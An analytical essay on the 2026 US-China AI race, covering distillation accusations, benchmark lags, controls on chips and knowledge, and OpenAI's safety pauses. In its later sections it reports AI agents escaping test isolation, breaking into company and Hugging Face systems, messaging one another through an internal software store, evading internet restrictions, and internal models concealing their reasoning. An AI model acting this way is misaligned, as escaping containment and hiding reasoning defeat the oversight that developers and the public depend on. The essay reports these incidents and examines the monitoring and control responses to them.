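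The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it makes AI development "significantly shorter" and cheaper. They don't say in their summary how much time it saves. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

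The Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though some web pages in its data contained them.

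Several American companies, which can see how customers use their models, reported large-scale distillation, so the evidence that it took place is fairly strong. The NSA, CISA and FBI also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. The evidence for this is weaker, because a large collection effort may yield little of value. Most of what East Germany's Stasi collected, for example, probably made little difference.

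Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. Apart from some versions of GPT-4, none of them existed when DeepSeek released R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on the list, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but it could not have used them to train the original R1.

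The volume of data is a poor guide to its value. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they contained about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many, but it used most of those in *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *post-training*, the later stage that teaches particular skills, a much smaller set of good worked solutions can make a large difference.

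In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated the claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Just Security, which published a case for government action against distillation, is more cautious and raises the question of how much capability the campaigns transferred. To answer it, researchers would need to know how well the Chinese models would have performed without the distilled data. Only the models' developers could test this, by training otherwise identical models with and without the data.

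### Measured lags

Several organizations measure how far Chinese or *open-weight* models trail the leaders. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models in 2026 are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

Epoch AI uses its index to compare all the leading American and Chinese models since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks that included some its developers could not have seen. CAISI (2026) later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined skill at hacking and other cybersecurity tasks.

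| Source and date | Comparison | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 29 May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 by a stricter test |
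| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| CAISI, 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | General ability; cybersecurity | About 6 months; about 4 months |

Among American models, CAISI found GLM-5.2 most similar to GPT-5.2 in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The last row shows the number of months from each of those models' release to GLM-5.2's release in June 2026.

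The lag in cybersecurity seems to have shrunk from the six to ten months that UK AISI found in 2025. This is consistent with the claim that distillation sped up Chinese work, but equally consistent with larger Chinese models, better use of published research or more attention to cybersecurity. It therefore cannot show how much distillation contributed.

### The release of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 immediately beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of models for building the visible parts of websites. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that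 China had caught up.

Other results were much less favourable to K3. It solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 well behind the best models. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

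Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He called it "somewhat distilled" and thought its post-training was closer to the leaders' than its pre-training was. That would fit the agencies' allegation that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, so its data could have improved K3 only in the last few weeks of training, after the base model was built.

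The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results. A model trained on another model's answers can learn only from the answers it gets, and American companies block many requests for help with hacking. Even so, another Chinese company, Z.ai, soon narrowed the gap with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

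Anthropic researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic had introduced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, about five months before their analysis. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. However, GLM-5.3 had not necessarily caught up, because it was being compared with a model from the spring.

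### Why benchmark gaps can mislead

Developers can train a model for public tests deliberately, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81 on a public software-engineering test, but 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on one that CAISI had kept private.

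Easy tests also hide large differences. CAISI gives each model an overall score, and the difference between two scores shows how much better one model's odds of solving a task are:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in score ÷ 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. On an easy test where V4 Pro already solves 95 per cent of the tasks, the same advantage would add less than five percentage points. This is one reason to be careful with the 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index.

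Converting a gap in scores into months requires further choices. Leading scores jump with each new release, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that measuring from the nearest weaker model or the nearest stronger one biases the result in opposite directions, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. For example, on one widely used ranking, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, released twelve weeks earlier, but not Fable 5, released the previous month, so a writer could use either date to describe the gap.

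Estimates of the lag also depend on the statistical rule used, and the same data can support figures from four to eight months. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better, which gives an average lag of four months. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

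A lag of the same length also leaves a larger capability gap when the technology is improving faster. Seven months of progress equaled 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index at the pace it measured before reasoning models, and about 8 points at the later pace.

### From a measured lag to a lead

A measured lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a lead is how long the follower still needs to catch up. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. A follower with stolen weights could catch up almost at once, but one that lacks the chips for the next step could take much longer. UK AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in American models' cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3 matched at least part of one of those jumps within weeks.

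Public models also leave out much of what the leading companies have. A company may keep a model back for safety tests, for commercial reasons or to hide its progress. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. The true gap between two projects is

gap in completion dates = gap in release dates + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose a leader tests a finished model privately for three months before releasing it. Four months after that release, a follower releases an equally good model that it had tested privately for one month. The leader finished its model six months before the follower did. These figures are hypothetical because companies rarely say when they finished a model. A follower that wants to attract customers may wait less time to release a finished model than a leader with a dangerous new capability.

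When a company holds a model back, competitors also cannot train their own models on its outputs (distillation) until the company gives them some form of access. The company's unpublished methods and the model's weights can still leak while only its staff use the model.

### The same results from two companies

At least in mathematics, American companies are much closer to one another than the best Chinese models are to the American leaders. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

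Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's method on 16 October, without human input. If that date is right, the model could not have got the idea from OpenAI's release ten days later.

It happened again on 23 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that some families of algebraic formulas require far more additions and multiplications than others.

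These coincidences suggest that neither company had a long lead in this kind of mathematics, and that close rivals can reach the same result without stealing it, as physicists in several countries did with the idea of a reactor. Having such close rivals also limits how much time the leader can spend on precautions, because that time depends on its lead over its nearest competitor. A company that is six months ahead of every Chinese developer but only two weeks ahead of another American one has at most two weeks for precautions.

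However, companies choose when to publish. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as it hears that a rival is about to publish one, so two proofs released on the same day might have been finished weeks apart. A rumour of success could also have prompted one company to point its models at a problem that the other had solved. And matching results attract more attention than results from only one company, so two examples may make the companies look more evenly matched than they are.

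The proofs reveal very little about how either company trained its models. Mathematicians can check every line of a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. The two companies may have developed different training methods that work equally well, or similar ones based on the same published research and on staff who had worked at both. One may also have learned something from the other through a leak. An outsider would expect to see matching results in all three cases.

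## Whether controls on AI knowledge can preserve a safety margin

Even if companies and governments try to stop leaks, a competitor can still make the same discovery on its own. A control on AI knowledge therefore protects a lead only against rivals that depend on what the control blocks. The control also has to last long enough for the leader to finish testing. The table compares six controls that companies or governments used or proposed in 2026.

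| Control | What it blocks | Whom it slows | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Copying a finished model | Any thief, including American rivals | Until the first successful theft |
| Secrecy about training methods | Technique information | All competitors | Months; about four in the case of o1 |
| Restricted release | Use of a model and distillation from it | Everyone without access | A few months in the case of Claude Mythos Preview |
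| Limits on distillation | Mass collection of a model's answers | Mainly Chinese companies | Until they find another way to collect answers |
| US rule on remote use of chips | Computing power, not knowledge | Chinese companies | Until they find or make other chips |
| China's proposed export controls | Chinese models and techniques | Foreign users | Unknown; the list is not final |

### Protecting weights and training methods

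A thief who steals a model's weights once has the finished model, so security that has worked for years can fail in a day. But the thief gets only that model, and the leader can start to rebuild its lead with the next one.

Good security also takes time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei mainly wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

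Training methods are harder to keep secret because many employees need to know them and can take them to another job. Rivals may also develop similar methods themselves, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Some of a leader's skill may be better protected. In *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Guive Assadi points to "taste", a form of tacit knowledge that helps researchers judge which problems are worth pursuing. How much time taste gives a leader depends on whether the best company's researchers have much better taste than those at its closest competitor. Assadi treats this as an open question.

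### Restricting who can use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The company said the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

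Such a release is meant to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people fix weaknesses before attackers everywhere have the same tools. OpenAI also reserves some abilities for vetted users through separate programmes for cyber defence and the life sciences, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

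The public waited about two months for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders had about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that could also build complete attacks. Restricted release also keeps competitors from distilling a model, but it is unclear from the dates whether GLM-5.3 would have arrived sooner without the restriction.

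Once a company sells access to a model, distillation becomes much harder to prevent. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He proposes punishing fraud instead, such as hiding who is behind thousands of accounts. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built models on "theft".

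Fedasiuk expects that stopping large-scale distillation would slow Chinese companies but not stop them, because they also do serious research of their own. He also thinks that a market in which nobody could distil American models would protect two or three leading companies and hurt everyone who adapts their work.

China may also restrict AI exports. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source exports.

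These controls would do little to preserve an American lead, since they restrict knowledge leaving China, which is mostly behind. They could matter more to foreign companies that download Chinese models, and to criminals who want a powerful model without safeguards. If China used them to stop the release of model weights, American testers could still try the models online, but would learn less about how they work.

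### Chips compared with uranium

Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restricts computing power, which affects how much a rival can do with what it knows.

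Groves's uranium monopoly weakened when prospectors found more ore. Chips are a stronger bottleneck in this respect because a country that wants its own supply has to build very advanced factories and learn to run them.

In other ways, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. A company can use chips in another country over the internet, whereas uranium has to cross the border. A bomb also requires a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium, while a company with too few chips can still train a smaller model, take longer or look for a method that needs less computing.

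The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed. A rival slowed this much would need twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present capability.

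That estimate is probably near the upper end of what the new rule could achieve. A licensing rule may leave Moonshot with some overseas computing, and the company could make up for less frequent releases by improving each one more. The estimate is also a forecast, and readers cannot judge the motives of the people who passed it on.

Controls on chips and on information affect each other. The Soviet Union used a stolen design to get around its shortage of enriched uranium, and a leaked training method that saves computing could help a company get around a shortage of chips. Assadi suggests that the two kinds of control may work better together. He also argues that spying matters more if AI progress depends on a few abstract ideas, and less if it comes mainly from larger models and more computing. In the second case, chips would be the main bottleneck and a stolen idea would save little time.

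An American company that trusts chip controls too much could overestimate its lead and plan tests that it does not have time to finish. The CIA overestimated the American lead in a similar way when it relied on the uranium monopoly.

### An illustration with two controls

Controls aimed at China leave the gap between American companies unchanged. The following illustration, with invented figures, shows how much this can matter.

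A leading American company has just finished a model and wants three months to test it. Without leaks, its closest American rival would need four months to build an equally good model, and its closest Chinese rival would need eight. Leaks save each rival 0.6 months of work every month. The time a rival takes to catch up is

time to catch up = months of work remaining ÷ (rival's own speed + leak rate)

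A rival normally does one month of work each month, so its own speed is 1. The American rival therefore catches up after 4 ÷ 1.6 = 2.5 months, half a month before the tests end.

The leader could improve its security, which cuts the leak rate for both rivals from 0.6 to 0.25. Or the government could restrict chips, which halves the Chinese rival's own speed, as Moonshot expects, but does not affect leaks.

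| Control | American rival catches up (months) | Chinese rival catches up (months) | Margin left after three months of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Better security | 3.2 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Chip restriction | 2.5 | 7.3 | −0.5 |
| Both | 3.2 | 10.7 | 0.2 |

The chip restriction slows the Chinese rival more than better security does, but it does not help the leader finish its tests, because the American rival still catches up first. Better security creates a margin of about six days, which is easy to lose. If the security work delayed the leader's model until the American rival had only three months of work left, that rival would catch up after 2.4 months, and the leader would have been slightly better off without the extra security.

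The result would change if the two American companies agreed to test for three months at the same time. The Chinese rival would become the nearest active competitor, and it would need five months even without either control. The margin would be two months, and a chip restriction would raise it to 4.3 months. In this example, the chip restriction helps with testing only if the American companies also stop racing each other.

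The formula treats leaks as a steady flow, so it does not cover a theft of model weights, which could remove the whole lead at once. It also assumes that a shortage of chips does not make a company less able to use leaked methods. If it does, chip restrictions would slow the company by more than the table shows.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

A company that has time for safety work may use that time for something else. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped part of its most advanced work, which offers some evidence on this.

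The first pause followed a serious accident in July, when OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into some of the company's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, an unreleased research model did most of this. The agents used an internal software store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

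On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have what its safety rules call a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

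Other research slowed down too. Many computing jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first. A new system that monitored what the models were doing used roughly 20 per cent of the computing power spent on running them. OpenAI said the security work had been very expensive and had delayed its research.

The second pause began after a smaller escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around the internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

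OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two more barriers to internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause also covered use of these models with tools.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of every advanced reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence falls short. Advanced training now runs without internet access.

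A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would have helped in September after someone decided to stop the job, but it does not shorten the time people take to decide.

OpenAI clearly gave up some development time for safety in two pauses that lasted about 25 days in total, although neither stopped all of its work. That is a small part of its measured lead over Chinese companies, but it could have equaled or exceeded its lead over Anthropic.

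The pauses are weaker evidence that a longer lead makes a company more careful. OpenAI acted because its models had escaped and GPT-6 Astra looked dangerous, and nothing suggests that it had just learned it was further ahead. It also held Astra back only briefly, launching it by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

OpenAI's competitors did not immediately follow its example. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by November it had delayed its own next model.

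In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be difficult. The article also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Slowing research can free chips for paying customers, so safety may not be a company's only reason to consider a pause.

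Altman acknowledged that the new focus on safety would have drawbacks, but he thought they were worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) present the company as asking for outside help to slow development.

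OpenAI and Anthropic both made broader proposals on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would need better safeguards before each increase in capability. Anthropic's Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

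These proposals fit the illustration above, in which an agreement between the American companies gave them more time than either control did. They also suggest that neither company thinks it can safely slow down much on its own. But a company gives up little by supporting a limit that its competitors have not yet accepted, so the delays are better evidence of the companies' priorities than the proposals are.

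### Keeping models inside the company

Some AI researchers want to protect the public by withholding the strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

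Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it and competitors from distilling it. The company could still sell some of the benefits, for example through science or mathematics products that use the model without giving customers full access.

This would not remove the dangers of training and using the model. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring its models during research. When its staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well.

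The leading company could also use an internal model for its own AI research, which could widen its technical lead without improving safety. Competitors would not see this progress, which would make mutual restraint harder, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The company's managers would mostly determine whether the time goes to safety. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

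### Arguments for and against secrecy

Assadi argues that people who care about AI safety should oppose espionage even if they do not mind which company wins. Spying tends to shrink the leader's lead and reveal how close the rivals are, which makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It also makes competitors more hostile. Assadi thinks the discovery of Alan Nunn May's spying in 1946 may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

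He gives this hostility the most weight. A shorter lead can sometimes reduce the danger, since a rival that is far behind may see reckless development as its only chance. But greater hostility raised the risk under all conditions in the models he considered.

A reader's comment on Assadi's article raises the serious objection that the leader would not know it was ahead if secrecy worked perfectly. It might cautiously assume that its rival was at least level, and so do only the minimum of safety work or even consider sabotage or war. The wartime American fear of a German bomb shows that a leader can make this mistake, at least for a time.

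Competitors can get some idea of one another's progress from public AI models, but not from unreleased ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. They also cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A leader that agreed with those analysts would have a reason to rush its tests or to use its advantage before it disappeared.

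Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people who might reduce them. Assadi cites Wellerstein's warning that secrecy rules are slow to disappear and may not stop a technology from spreading. He adds that the United States built a huge hydrogen-bomb arsenal early in the Cold War without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it, and suggests that secrecy may have contributed.

AI developers understand their systems less well than bomb designers understood theirs. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes concealed or misrepresented their reasoning. If only a few employees can study such a model, fewer people can notice when it does this.

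Strict security can also drive away talented people. The United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Assadi worries that background checks would particularly weaken careful AI projects, because the people they reject could join less careful ones.

However, outsiders can often investigate a danger without having a copy of the model. OpenAI did not publish its model weights after the Hugging Face break-in, but two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, produced their own reports on the incident. Publishing the weights would let many more people look for faults, but any rival or criminal could also obtain the model, and the company could not take it back. Relying on invited investigators also has a weakness, because a company can stop inviting them.

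A middle course is to protect weights and training methods while disclosing capabilities, accidents and safety methods. The Chernobyl operators, for example, needed to know what had gone wrong at the Leningrad nuclear plant but didn't need to know how to design a reactor.

OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. Any employee can propose that it disclose an incident, and if staff disagree, an internal safety group decides. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes how METR and three other organizations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, in a secure environment and under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a similar idea, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, among Amodei's principles for legislation.

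The main difficulty is that knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. OpenAI is improving the systems that score its models' behaviour during reinforcement learning so that these systems catch cheating. This should make the models safer, but a competitor that learned the method could also use it to train more capable ones. News of a capability can also help a rival, as the Bravo test helped Soviet designers. A detailed report on a model's escape might show attackers which weaknesses to look for.

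Companies could reduce these risks by fixing a weakness before they describe it, and by giving sensitive test results only to governments or outside assessors. But competitors are unlikely to slow down together unless each can see that the others are slowing down too. A company can announce that it has stopped a training run without revealing its methods, as OpenAI did in August. Its competitors would have more reason to respond if an outside assessor could confirm that the run had stopped.
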